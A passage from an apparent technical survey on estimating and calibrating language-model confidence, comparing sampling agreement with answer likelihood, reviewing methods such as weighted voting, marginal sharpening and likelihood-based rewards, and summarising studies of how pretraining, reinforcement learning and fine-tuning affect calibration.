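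Fixed markers are simpler. Zhou, Liu and colleagues ask the model to put its answer inside a tag, and they end the trace just before the opening tag's closing bracket so that no token straddles the boundary. *GeneralThinker* (2026) replaces the content of the box that holds the final answer. Both methods make it clear where the answer begins, but the model can still state it earlier in the trace.

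A third option is to cut the trace early, let the model write the rest again, and check whether it reaches the same answer. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara et al., 2026) does this after 75% of each trace's tokens. This estimates the probability that the model will eventually reach the answer, without forcing it to answer early. On a set of olympiad-level science problems, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B returned to its original answer 66% of the time when that answer was right, but only 22% when it was wrong. Many wrong answers were therefore still undecided three-quarters of the way through, even though answer probabilities in this model family tend to collapse by the end of the trace.

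### Voting, path probability and their combination

Instead of scoring only the answer, one can use the probability of the entire response. Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, call a trace together with its answer a reasoning path. They judge a confidence estimate by its expected Brier score. If the estimate is unbiased, this splits into two parts:

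expected Brier score = estimation error + model error

The estimation error is the average squared distance between the estimate and the true answer marginal p. The model error is the squared distance between p and the outcome. More samples reduce the estimation error but don't change the model error.

For voting, the estimation error is p(1 − p)/n. If a correct answer has p = 0.75, the estimation error with twenty samples is 0.009 and the model error is 0.0625. A perfect estimate of p would remove only about an eighth of the total error.

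The second method in the comparison uses each path's probability r as its confidence, or zero if the path never appears in the sample. The chance of missing a path in n samples is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls exponentially with n, so Zhou, Tan and colleagues conclude that the estimation error does too. But the model error is large, because the probability of one answer is split among many paths. A correct path with a probability of 0.01 has a model error of 0.98, even if the model nearly always reaches the right answer.

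Their combined method adds up the probabilities of all the distinct sampled paths that lead to the same answer. With enough samples, the sum approaches p, so the model error is the same as for voting. To see how fast this happens, suppose that k equally likely paths lead to the answer. Each has a probability of p/k, and the sum falls short of p by an average of:

p × (1 − p/k)ⁿ

With p = 0.75, ten paths and 50 samples, the average shortfall is 0.015, while the standard error of voting is 0.061. The combined method is clearly better for short outputs with few variants.

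When traces are long, the sum is far too small. In the experiments by Müller and colleagues, the average response length ranged from 286 to 2,403 tokens across datasets. If the geometric mean of the token probabilities is 0.9, a response of 286 tokens has a probability of about 10⁻¹³. An answer with p = 0.75 could then have ten trillion paths leading to it. Fifty samples would cover almost none of them, and the sum would be about 3 × 10⁻¹². The error still falls exponentially in theory, but the decline would only become noticeable after trillions of samples. Müller and colleagues saw a similar problem with a score that multiplied confidences over all the tokens of a response, which was close to zero for every long output, whether right or wrong.

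Zhou, Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the exponential rate no longer holds for answers with very low probabilities. The formula shows that it also no longer holds for a highly probable answer if each of its reasoning paths is improbable.

Choosing an answer requires only the relative sizes of the sums, but small samples distort these too, because they count path probabilities twice. A likely path appears in the sample more often and also adds a larger number to the sum. When repeats are rare, the expected sum is roughly n times the sum of the *squared* path probabilities. In the following invented example, three paths lead to answer A, each with a probability of 0.10, and sixty paths lead to answer B, each with a probability of 0.01.

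| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer marginal | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Expected sum with 10 samples | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Expected sum with 100 samples | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Expected sum with 1,000 samples | 0.30 | 0.60 |

With ten samples, the combined method ranks A above B, although the model reaches B twice as often. This could help if correct answers tend to have more probable reasoning paths, but the method's score no longer estimates each answer's marginal probability.

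Zhou, Tan and colleagues tested the methods on four competition mathematics datasets, mainly with a seven-billion-parameter model. They also added a pruning step, which fits two overlapping distributions to the path probabilities and drops most of the paths that seem to belong to the lower one. These are the averages over the four datasets.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Path probability | 21.9% | 0.73 |
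| Voting | 24.8% | 0.13 |
| Combined, with pruning | 26.1% | 0.12 |

The combined method with pruning matched voting's best accuracy with 50% to 71% fewer samples, which is where the headline figure of a 50% cut comes from. On the MATH dataset, it needed 32 samples instead of 64. Without pruning, the combination did not reduce the number of samples on two of the four datasets, so discarding improbable paths produced much of the benefit.

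These experiments do not directly test the theory for long traces. An ECE of 0.73 with an accuracy of 22% requires confidences close to 1, but the product of several hundred token probabilities would be close to 0. The path-probability scores must therefore have been normalised, probably by taking the geometric mean, whereas the theorem is about unnormalised probabilities. In another test, with a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 that writes long traces, the researchers computed the probability only from the text after the thinking. With 16 samples, accuracy on problems from a US mathematics competition rose from 70.4% with voting to 76.5%. This is good evidence that probabilities can be useful weights for votes, but the gain cannot come from covering most of the possible paths.

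### Sharpening the answer marginal

The example with answers A and B also shows how two ways of sharpening a model's output differ. Power sampling raises the probability of each complete response to a power and then rescales. With a power of 2, the three paths to A have a total weight of 3 × 0.10² = 0.03 and the sixty paths to B have 60 × 0.01² = 0.006, so A is more likely. Marginal sharpening, which Arzhantsev and colleagues propose, adds up the probabilities of the paths to each answer before raising the total to a power. A then has a weight of 0.30² = 0.09 and B has 0.60² = 0.36, so B is more likely.

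For a power K, the target distribution is:

sharpened P(a | x) = P(a | x)ᴷ / Σ P(b | x)ᴷ, over all answers b

At K = 1, this is the answer marginal. As K grows, more of the probability goes to the most probable answer, which is also the one voting would choose given unlimited samples. If three answers have marginals of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, K = 4 changes them to about 0.94, 0.06 and 0.001.

Nobody can compute the marginal exactly, but for whole numbers K there is a useful identity. If z₁ to z_K are independent traces, the average of a product is the product of the averages, so:

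P(a | x)ᴷ = the expected value of P(a | x, z₁) × … × P(a | x, z_K)

The method samples K traces and writes one answer that follows all of them. At each step, it multiplies each candidate token's probabilities across the traces, rescales the products to sum to one and draws a token. This favours tokens that are plausible after every trace. The method can approximate the expected value better by using several groups of K traces and giving more weight to groups that fit the answer so far.

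With a single group, the product can behave very differently from a vote. Suppose that the fixed answer has likelihoods of 0.98, 0.95, 0.10 and 0.97 after four traces, and that only one other answer is possible. The product is 0.090 for the fixed answer and 0.00003 for its rival, so the fixed answer gets 99.97% of the probability. If the third likelihood is one in a million instead of 0.10, the fixed answer's product falls to 0.0000009 and the rival gets about 97%, although the fixed answer is still more likely after three of the four traces. After saturated traces, the result can depend on tiny probabilities that there is little reason to expect the model to get right. The probability of the final answer under this method is therefore not a suitable measure of confidence.

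Arzhantsev and colleagues measured accuracy, not confidence, using Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and 32 traces per problem. Voting was slightly more accurate on mathematics, where software can recognise equivalent answers. For the largest model, voting scored 93.2% on 500 problems and marginal sharpening scored 92.4% to 92.8%. On a set of programming contest problems, marginal sharpening scored 34.3% to 34.9% and voting scored 30.9%. Voting is less accurate here because programs rarely match exactly, whereas sharpening needs no matching because it produces a single program that is likely after many traces.

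### Weighted votes

A simpler way to combine probabilities with voting is to let some votes count more than others. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues call their version confidence-informed self-consistency, or CISC. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025), they compute a confidence cᵢ for each sampled response and turn it into a weight:

wᵢ = exp(cᵢ / T) / [exp(c₁ / T) + … + exp(cₙ / T)]

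The method then chooses the answer with the largest total weight. The temperature T controls only the weights, not how the model samples. When T is very large, all the weights are equal and the method is ordinary voting. When T is close to zero, the method chooses the answer given in the most confident response.

Suppose three responses answer 7 with confidences of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50, and two answer 6 with confidences of 0.95 and 0.90. Ordinary voting gives 7 a share of 0.60. The answer 7 still wins at T = 1, with 0.51 of the weight, but 6 wins at T = 0.2, with 0.81. The researchers chose T using a tenth of their data, separately for each model and type of confidence.

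They tested nine models on four reasoning datasets. The last column of the table shows how many ordinary votes it took to match ten weighted ones.

| Confidence in each response | ECE after temperature scaling | Within-question discrimination | Ordinary votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 11.1 |
| Written, 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 14.4 |
| Length-normalised likelihood | 0.090 | 59.0% | 14.6 |
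| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 18.6 |

The best-calibrated score was the least useful for weighting. Taubenfeld and colleagues explain this with the example of a model that is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% of the time on hard ones. A score of 0.95 for every response to an easy question and 0.05 for every response to a hard one is perfectly calibrated, but it gives all responses to the same question equal weight. To be useful for weighting, a score must separate right from wrong responses to the same question. Within-question discrimination, a version of AUROC that compares only such pairs, measures this directly.

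The models in this test date from 2024, and the advantage seems less reliable for newer reasoning models on harder problems. Iwase and colleagues computed AUROC within each problem for five such models on four mathematics and science benchmarks. The averages ranged from 0.44 to 0.72 for P(True) and from 0.35 to 0.76 for a score based on token probabilities near the end of the trace. For one model, the second score's average AUROC was below 0.5 on all four benchmarks, so giving more weight to its confident responses would tend to favour wrong answers.

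The paper's own weights, based on how often an answer reappears after the model rewrites the last quarter of the trace, did best in 15 of the 20 combinations. In the median case, weighted voting needed 4.6 times fewer tokens to reach the accuracy at which ordinary voting levels off. This suggests that for current reasoning models, resampling from partway through a trace is often more informative than the probabilities at its end.

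A weighted share of 0.81 does not estimate how often the model gives the answer, so its calibration needs to be tested separately.

### Multiplying likelihood and disagreement

A method called CoCoA scores the uncertainty of one generated answer instead of choosing among several. It multiplies an uncertainty based on the answer's likelihood by the average dissimilarity between the answer and the other samples:

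uncertainty of a = −log P(a | x) × [sum of (1 − s(a, yᵢ)) over n samples] / n

The similarity s ranges from 0 to 1, so with exact matching the second factor is 1 minus the agreement rate. Some versions normalise the first factor by length. An answer with a likelihood of 0.50 and an agreement rate of 0.80 has an uncertainty of 0.69 × 0.20, or about 0.14.

The product is high only if the answer is improbable and the samples disagree with it. Multiplying the two factors makes sense when they have different weaknesses. For example, unusual wording lowers the likelihood of a correct answer, but the samples will still agree with it under a good similarity measure.

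After a reasoning trace, the product can understate uncertainty. If the program computes the likelihood only for the final answer, and the model gives that answer a probability near 1, the first factor is almost zero. An answer with a likelihood of 0.999 and an agreement rate of 0.20 has an uncertainty of 0.001 × 0.80 = 0.0008. It would look far more certain than the answer in the previous example, although four out of five samples disagree with it. Averaging the likelihood over several traces would avoid this, but the two factors would then measure nearly the same thing.

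### Reference answers as training rewards

Researchers also train models using the likelihood of a fixed answer after a trace. In the usual reinforcement learning for reasoning, the model writes a trace and an answer, and a checker gives a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. VeriFree, a method by Zhou, Liu and colleagues, discards the model's answer, puts the dataset's reference answer after the trace and uses the likelihood of that reference answer as the reward. This requires no checker, which helps in fields such as law and chemistry, where simple rules are often not enough to tell whether an answer is right.

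If only one string counts as correct, the expected reward is the same as with exact matching. Zhou, Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting training signal is also no noisier, by the same argument that favours averaged likelihoods over votes. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that this guarantee depends on a unique answer string. The method also worked well when other wordings were possible. It raised a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad and difficult exam, from 33.3% to 46.9%. Training with a second model as the checker gave 47.0%.

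Long reference answers cause the same problem as long reasoning paths. If each token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 100 tokens has a likelihood of 0.00003, which is too small to be a useful reward. RLPR, another method from 2025, averages the token probabilities instead of multiplying them. *GeneralThinker* uses the log-likelihood, which is −10.5 in this example.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared these options for Qwen and Llama models on two datasets with short, checkable answers and two with long ones. On short answers, all the likelihood-based rewards did slightly better than ordinary 0-or-1 rewards. On long answers, training with the plain likelihood made no progress. Only the log-likelihood worked well in every setting, but on long answers it did no better than ordinary fine-tuning without reasoning, and the models' reasoning traces became very short. A higher likelihood for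 the reference answer alone therefore doesn't show that a model has learned to reason better.

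## When each number matches the chance of being right

Both measures describe what a model tends to write, which can be false. Han, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Generation Process*, give the example of a model that answers "3" to "1 + 1 = ?" in eight of ten samples. The agreement rate is 0.8, but the answer has no chance of being right. They left self-consistency out of their comparison of confidence methods for this reason, and because it needs several responses per question. Likelihood has the same problem, since a model could give "3" a probability of 0.8 under teacher forcing.

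Their own method samples 30 answers to each training question and trains the model to predict the share that match the reference answer, rather than the share that agree with each other. This requires training questions with known answers.

The example shows that agreement and correctness are different quantities, but they could still match on average. Calibration is a property of a whole set of questions. Suppose a model's top answer has 80% agreement on each of 1,000 questions, and 800 of those answers are right. The score is calibrated at that level, and "1 + 1 = 3" may be one of the 200 errors. Such a match needs an explanation if nobody trained the model to produce it.

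### Why pretraining might produce calibration

Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation for base models, which have only been pretrained. They define the model's confidence as the answer marginal of its most probable answer. The agreement rate at a temperature of 1 estimates this marginal.

Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log P for the text that actually comes next. Suppose that on some set of questions the top answer has a marginal of 0.70 but is right only 60% of the time. The model could then lower its loss by moving probability from the top answer to the others until the split is 0.60 to 0.40. When the top answer is right, the correct text becomes less probable by a factor of 0.6/0.7. When it is wrong, the correct text becomes more probable by a factor of 0.4/0.3. The average change in the loss is:

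−0.6 × ln(0.6/0.7) − 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.092 − 0.115 = −0.023

The adjustment multiplies the probability of every wording of the top answer by the same factor, here 0.643, and rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. The factor may depend only on the model's confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on its top answers exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss. They also prove that a model is close to calibrated if and only if such adjustments can lower its loss only slightly.

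The next step is the conjecture that pretraining removes any gain that is easy for the model to learn. An earlier theorem supports the weaker claim that if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, minimising the loss over somewhat larger networks leaves little to gain from them. No one has proved this for the way developers train language models.

It remains to explain when the adjustment is easy to learn. A model writes one token at a time, so it has to spread the change over its next-token probabilities. Let g be the probability that the response will end at the top answer if it continues with a particular token. The definition of the adjustment then gives:

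new probability ∝ old probability × (1 − g + 0.643 × g)

If a token makes the top answer certain, g is 1 and the token gets the full reduction. If a token rules that answer out, its factor is 1, so it gets no reduction. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can compute the new probabilities from the old ones and the values of g. The proof shows that a model with access to g could represent the adjustment, but not that training would produce it.

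Before it writes the first token, the model therefore needs to estimate what answer it will give, whether or not that answer is correct. From this, Nakkiran and colleagues predict that a base model will be calibrated on questions where it can easily learn to predict its own distribution of answers.

The argument is limited to the most probable answer, because calibrating every answer at once would take more adjustments than a model can learn. It also assumes that the questions resemble the pretraining data, so Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised by poor calibration on TruthfulQA, which collects common misconceptions. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people write, so where people often repeat a falsehood, the model must give that falsehood a high probability to achieve a low loss.

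### Tests of the prediction

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. They used mathematics problems from GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2, and factual questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Each prompt contained five solved examples that showed the model whether to respond with a word or phrase, a full sentence or, for mathematics only, written reasoning. They sampled 50 responses per question at a temperature of 1.

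| Model | Style of response | Calibration of the agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Word or phrase | Good in nearly all cases |
| Base | Full sentence | Good in nearly all cases |
| Base | Reasoning | Underconfident |
| Instruction-tuned | Word, phrase or sentence | Often overconfident |
| Instruction-tuned | Reasoning | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

Base models with fewer than a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as large ones, although they were right less often. The same base models were calibrated on these mathematics problems when they answered immediately, so mathematics did not prevent good calibration either.

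Reasoning makes base models underconfident. Suppose 45% of a model's reasoning traces reach the right answer, and the other 55% contain different mistakes and end at a dozen different numbers. The right answer is by far the most common, but its agreement rate is only 0.45. If this happens on most questions, answers with 45% agreement will be right nearly all the time. Nakkiran and colleagues saw this pattern on GSM8K. It fits their theory, because a model that needs to work through a problem usually can't predict its final answer in advance.

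To test this explanation directly, they also added a small set of extra weights to each of five Qwen2.5 base models and trained these weights to predict, straight from a GSM8K question, the distribution of answers that the original model would give. Where this prediction was poor, calibration tended to be poor too. Most of the poor cases involved reasoning, so the correlation could partly reflect some other effect of reasoning. But the smallest model was also hard to predict and badly calibrated when it answered in full sentences without reasoning.

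### What reinforcement learning changes

The argument from pretraining depends on the loss function. Suppose there is a set of questions that a model can't tell apart, where answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B is right 40% of the time. Let q be the probability that the model answers A. The two training objectives favour different values of q:

average log-probability of the right answer = 0.6 × ln q + 0.4 × ln(1 − q), which is highest at q = 0.6

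average reward for right answers = 0.6 × q + 0.4 × (1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2 × q, which is highest at q = 1

Under the reward, the best policy is to answer A every time. The agreement rate is then 1, even though A is still right only 60% of the time.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, make a stronger claim, that every optimal model puts all its probability on a single response. Their proof shows only that one such optimum exists, since a model that divides its probability among several correct responses earns the same reward. But overconfidence needs only the incentive in the example above. When they trained a Qwen3 model with eight billion parameters on mathematics, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its overconfidence increased. (For solutions this long, the scores were probably either length-normalised or written by the model.)

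Calibration depends more on the method of further training than on whether a model has had any. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The base version was fairly well calibrated, and so was a version fine-tuned to imitate example responses, using the same loss as pretraining. The third version, which had this fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), was much worse calibrated. DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

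Overconfidence can be severe on hard questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. The samples were collected by 53 participants in a graduate course, who drew 50 per question at a temperature of 1. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, the largest model had an average agreement rate of 0.89, but its most common answer was right only 48% of the time. Even when at least 80% of its samples agreed, the answer was wrong 48% of the time. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini had a lower agreement rate and was slightly more accurate. The participants had not recorded the exact model versions, but Ding found the same pattern in a small repeat with fixed versions. Ding did not have access to the base models, so the study can't show how much of this overconfidence came from post-training.

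Written reasoning reduced the ECE of GPT-4.1 mini on this test from 0.30 to 0.22. This doesn't contradict the results for base models. Reasoning can spread out a model's answers, which improves calibration if the model was overconfident but worsens it if the model was already calibrated.

Models trained to reason may respond differently. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without reasoning from the same weights. For each problem, he measured the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers match:

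chance of a match = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Here, n is the number of wrong samples and nₐ is the number that give wrong answer a. If four of six wrong samples give the same answer and the other two each give a different answer of their own, the chance is 12/30, or 0.4.

Turning reasoning on raised the average in all ten combinations of model and benchmark. For the smaller model on a set of 500 mathematics problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51. Wrong answers were therefore more likely to look like a consensus, but there were also fewer of them. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. Because these effects work against each other, a reasoning model's calibration has to be measured and can't be inferred from its accuracy.

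### What carries over to a fixed answer

The theory and the tests concern the answer marginal. When the marginal is calibrated, the likelihood of a fixed answer is calibrated too only if one string has nearly all of the answer's probability. In the earlier example about North America, the answer marginal of the US was 0.60, but the likelihood of "United States" was 0.22. If answers with a marginal of 0.60 are right 60% of the time, the agreement rate is calibrated and the likelihood is far too low. Raising every likelihood by the same rule would not fix this, because another answer with the same marginal might have only one common wording and a likelihood of 0.59.

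Multiple-choice letters and true/false answers avoid the problem, and early studies of calibration focused on them. According to Nakkiran and colleagues, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) found that the probabilities of such answers are often calibrated in base models. They cite the same paper and OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) as evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback often harms this calibration. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2025) later found that chat models' option probabilities were miscalibrated but still predicted correctness. Kadavath and colleagues also found that larger base models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but Nakkiran and colleagues saw no such trend for open-ended answers grouped by meaning.

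Even with a single wording, the theory predicts calibration only for the model's top answer. If someone supplies other answers and the model gives each a probability of 0.05, the theory does not imply that 5% of them are right.

After a model reasons, the likelihood it gives a fixed answer depends mainly on what its reasoning trace concludes. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* by swapping traces. They took questions that a Qwen3 model had answered with near certainty and replaced its reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different option. The model switched to the new option in 92% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and dataset, and again gave its answer a probability close to 1.

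They also sampled 64 responses per question and found that the chosen option had a probability above 0.99 in at least 94% of them, whether it was right or wrong. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards some of these responses over others, so it had almost no moderately confident responses to reinforce.

Althoubi combined six confidence signals in a linear model and found that a high answer likelihood can count against an answer. For the smaller Qwen3 model, the weight on answer log-likelihood was positive without reasoning and negative with it, so a formula fitted in one mode can be wrong in the other. The negative weight doesn't show that a high likelihood alone predicts errors, because the signals overlap and the other five may already account for its useful part.

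### Repairing the scores with marked answers

Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression all fit a function to the model's scores without changing the model. They differ in how flexible that function is.

Temperature scaling has one parameter, the constant T that divides the logits or, for a list of candidates, their log-likelihoods. T is set to the value that gives the right answers the highest average log-probability on a set of questions with known answers. An overconfident model needs a T above 1. If two options have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, T = 2 lowers the higher one to 0.81.

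Platt scaling has two parameters and works on a single confidence score c, so it also suits agreement rates:

new c = 1 / (1 + exp[−(a × ln(c / (1 − c)) + b)])

The slope a makes the scores more or less extreme, and b moves them all up or down. With two options, temperature scaling is the special case a = 1/T and b = 0. An agreement rate of exactly 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds, so it first needs a small adjustment towards 0.5.

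Isotonic regression sorts the marked answers by score and averages neighbouring results that are out of order. If five answers, from the lowest score to the highest, are wrong, right, wrong, right and right, the fitted values are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. This step function can fit curves that Platt scaling can't, but it also fits chance patterns in a small sample.

All three methods normally need marked answers, and often many of them. Estimating an accuracy of about 80% to within five percentage points, with 95% statistical confidence, takes roughly 250 marked answers at that one level of model confidence. The marked answers should also come from the same model, settings and kind of question as the answers to be scored. When Althoubi fitted his six-signal combination to Gemma models and applied it to Olmo models, the ECE was 0.343, compared with 0.097 for a combination fitted to the Olmo models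 themselves. Most combinations that he moved between model families still ranked answers well, so a ranking may remain useful after such a move even when a threshold does not.

Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, replace the marks with agreement. Their method works as follows:

1. Sample two responses to each of many unmarked questions.
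2. Compute a cheap score for the first response, such as its length-normalised likelihood.
3. Record 1 if the two final answers match and 0 if they don't.
4. Fit an isotonic regression that predicts the match from the score.

A single match is a very noisy measure of agreement, but matches averaged over many questions with similar scores estimate the average agreement rate at that score. After the fit, the model has to generate only one response per question, and the function converts that response's likelihood into a predicted agreement rate.

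Zollo and colleagues show that the remaining calibration error has two possible sources:

gap between confidence and accuracy ≤ gap between confidence and agreement + gap between agreement and accuracy

Adding more unmarked questions reduces the gap between confidence and agreement, but halving the guaranteed bound on that gap takes more than 64 times as many questions. It does not reduce the gap between agreement and accuracy, which is another form of Han and colleagues' objection. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond, that second gap would be about 0.4. Zollo and colleagues report that agreement tracked accuracy much better in their tests of 36 combinations of model and dataset, and that the method substantially improved calibration.

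### Restoring calibration through training

Several studies from 2026 change the model instead. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) took a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model already trained with reinforcement learning and trained copies of it in three ways on the same seven tasks. For the four classification tasks, confidence was the candidate-normalised likelihood of the label. For the other three, it was the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" when they asked the model whether its answer was correct, which is similar to P(True). The table gives averages over all seven tasks.

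| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| More reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

On the four classification tasks alone, supervised fine-tuning cut the average ECE of the candidate-normalised likelihood from 0.165 to 0.022. Contrary to the paper's abstract, more reinforcement learning did not make calibration worse, perhaps because the original model was already overconfident. A post-hoc function that preserves the order of the scores could not have produced the higher AUROC.

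Fine-tuning on ordinary reference solutions can damage a model's reasoning. When Xie and colleagues used the original GSM8K solutions, accuracy on that dataset fell from 92.5% to 83.1%. They avoided this by training on the model's own correct solutions, which raised accuracy to 94.6%. Identifying the correct solutions still requires marked answers, and they trained and tested on the same kinds of task, so the study doesn't show how well the method works on new ones.

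Better calibration also made thresholds more useful. In one application, the model looked up documents for a trivia question only when its confidence was below a threshold. For the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with a lookup only from 25% to 31%, because nearly all its confidence scores were close to 0 or 1. For the fine-tuned model, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%.

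Yaldiz and colleagues also found that supervised fine-tuning improved calibration more than reinforcement learning did but raised accuracy less. However, their fine-tuned models learned to answer without reasoning, which may explain much of the calibration improvement. To keep the reasoning, they combined reinforcement learning on the trace with a separate loss on the answer token. This loss pushes the answer's probability towards 1 if it is right, and pushes all the options towards equal probabilities if it is wrong. On commonsense questions, this lowered the largest model's ECE from 0.148 with ordinary reinforcement learning to 0.106, while accuracy fell from 83.8% to 82.4%.

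This loss leaves some overconfidence by design. If the model's answers are right with probability a and there are K options, the loss is lowest when the chosen option has a probability of a + (1 − a)/K. With two options and an accuracy of 60%, that probability is 0.80. Yaldiz and colleagues accept a floor of 1/K on the chosen option's probability so that the answer token doesn't contradict the reasoning before it.

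Other methods train the confidence that a model writes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the reward used by one of them, RLCR:

reward = z − (c − z)²

Here, c is the written confidence, and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The subtracted term is the Brier score. If answers are right with probability a, setting c to a maximizes the average reward, which is then a². Since a² rises with a, the model should have no reason to give up accuracy for calibration.

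In practice, training may still involve a trade-off between accuracy and calibration. Ma, Wen and colleagues argue that in an overconfident model, the updates that raise accuracy conflict with those that improve calibration. Their method, DCPO, therefore rewards the reasoning and the written confidence separately. On five mathematics benchmarks, it reduced a Qwen3 model's ECE from 0.435 to 0.128 and matched the accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning, while RLCR was less accurate. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) instead changes how training compares the responses to a question, and reports that this prevented the loss of calibration in two mathematics models without reducing accuracy.

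A model that learns to write well-calibrated confidence figures may still give the same wrong answer in every sample, with an answer likelihood close to 1. Better calibration in the written figures therefore doesn't guarantee better calibration in answer likelihood or sampled agreement.

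## What direct comparisons have found

Five studies have computed both a likelihood score and a sampling score for the same questions, with mixed results on which better separates right answers from wrong ones. Likelihood did better in three studies, and the two did almost equally well in a fourth. In the fifth, sampling did much better for some models and worse for others. Much of the variation between studies seems to come from response length and how each study measured agreement.

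### A task with exact answers

Torrielli and colleagues ran the most controlled of these comparisons, using their activation oracles, which are models that put another model's internal activations into words. An oracle receives a rescaled copy of those activations, added to its own at a few placeholder tokens in its prompt.

For each oracle, Torrielli and colleagues used 20 copies of the other model, each fine-tuned to give hints about one secret word without naming it. The oracle had to name the word. They took the copies for the two smaller oracles from earlier studies and trained the rest. They combined the 20 words with 100 prompts for the secretive model and three versions of the question to the oracle, which gave 6,000 samples for each method and oracle. Each sample had one right answer, so a program could mark the replies without a judge.

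The likelihood score came from the answer word in a greedy reply, and the agreement rate came from twenty replies sampled at temperature 1.

| Oracle | AUROC, likelihood | AUROC, agreement | ECE, likelihood | ECE, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.840 | 0.829 | 0.255 | 0.057 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.835 | 0.851 | 0.131 | 0.147 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.666 | 0.724 | 0.037 | 0.177 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.905 | 0.887 | 0.151 | 0.134 |

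On three oracles, the AUROCs of the two scores differ by less than 0.02. On Gemma-2-9B, agreement's AUROC is about 0.06 higher. Both scores have far higher AUROCs than the oracles' written confidence in their own answers, for which AUROCs were between 0.40 and 0.53.

Neither measure is consistently better calibrated. Agreement has a much lower ECE on Qwen3-8B, and likelihood has a much lower ECE on Gemma-2-9B. This is probably because the likelihood of one wording tends to be lower than the agreement rate, which counts every wording of the answer. On Qwen3-8B, the agreement rate was close to the accuracy, so the likelihood was too low. On Gemma-2-9B, the agreement rate was too high, so the likelihood was closer to the accuracy.

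The likelihood had a low ECE on Gemma-2-9B, but its Brier score of 0.162 was only slightly better than that of a constant confidence. The oracle was right 21.7% of the time, so giving every answer a confidence of 0.217 would have a Brier score of 0.170. On the other three oracles, agreement had a lower Brier score than the likelihood.

The 6,000 samples also cover only twenty words, so they provide less information than 6,000 independent samples would. Some words were much easier than others. With agreement on Qwen3-8B, for example, the oracle found "moon" 83% of the time and "rock" 12% of the time. The published standard errors were calculated as if the samples were independent, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. Torrielli and colleagues repeated several comparisons after resampling whole words, but they did not report this check for likelihood against agreement.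 The small gaps on three of the oracles are best read as ties.

The rule for extracting answers could also distort the agreement rate. The program took whichever of the twenty secret words appeared first in each reply, or the reply's first word if none appeared. Two unrelated wrong replies with no secret word would therefore count as agreeing if both started with "The".

### When the possible answers are known

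Torrielli and colleagues also computed a candidate-normalised likelihood over the twenty secret words. It ranked answers better than either free-text score on every oracle, with AUROCs from 0.922 to 0.959. Its ECE ranged from 0.078 to 0.131 and was the lowest of the three scores on the two larger oracles. Agreement was better calibrated on Qwen3-8B, and free-text likelihood was better calibrated on Gemma-2-9B.

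The method also chose better answers, raising accuracy from 41% to 65% on Qwen3-8B, from 23% to 53% on Qwen3.6-27B, from 22% to 59% on Gemma-2-9B and from 43% to 55% on Gemma-3-27B. On every oracle, at least 90% of the answers in the more confident half were correct.

Most of the gain came from excluding generic replies. When the oracles answered in free text, 98% to 100% of their wrong answers named none of the twenty words. They wrote "secret", "password", "yes" or nothing instead. In 32% to 48% of these cases, the secret word was the most probable of the twenty.

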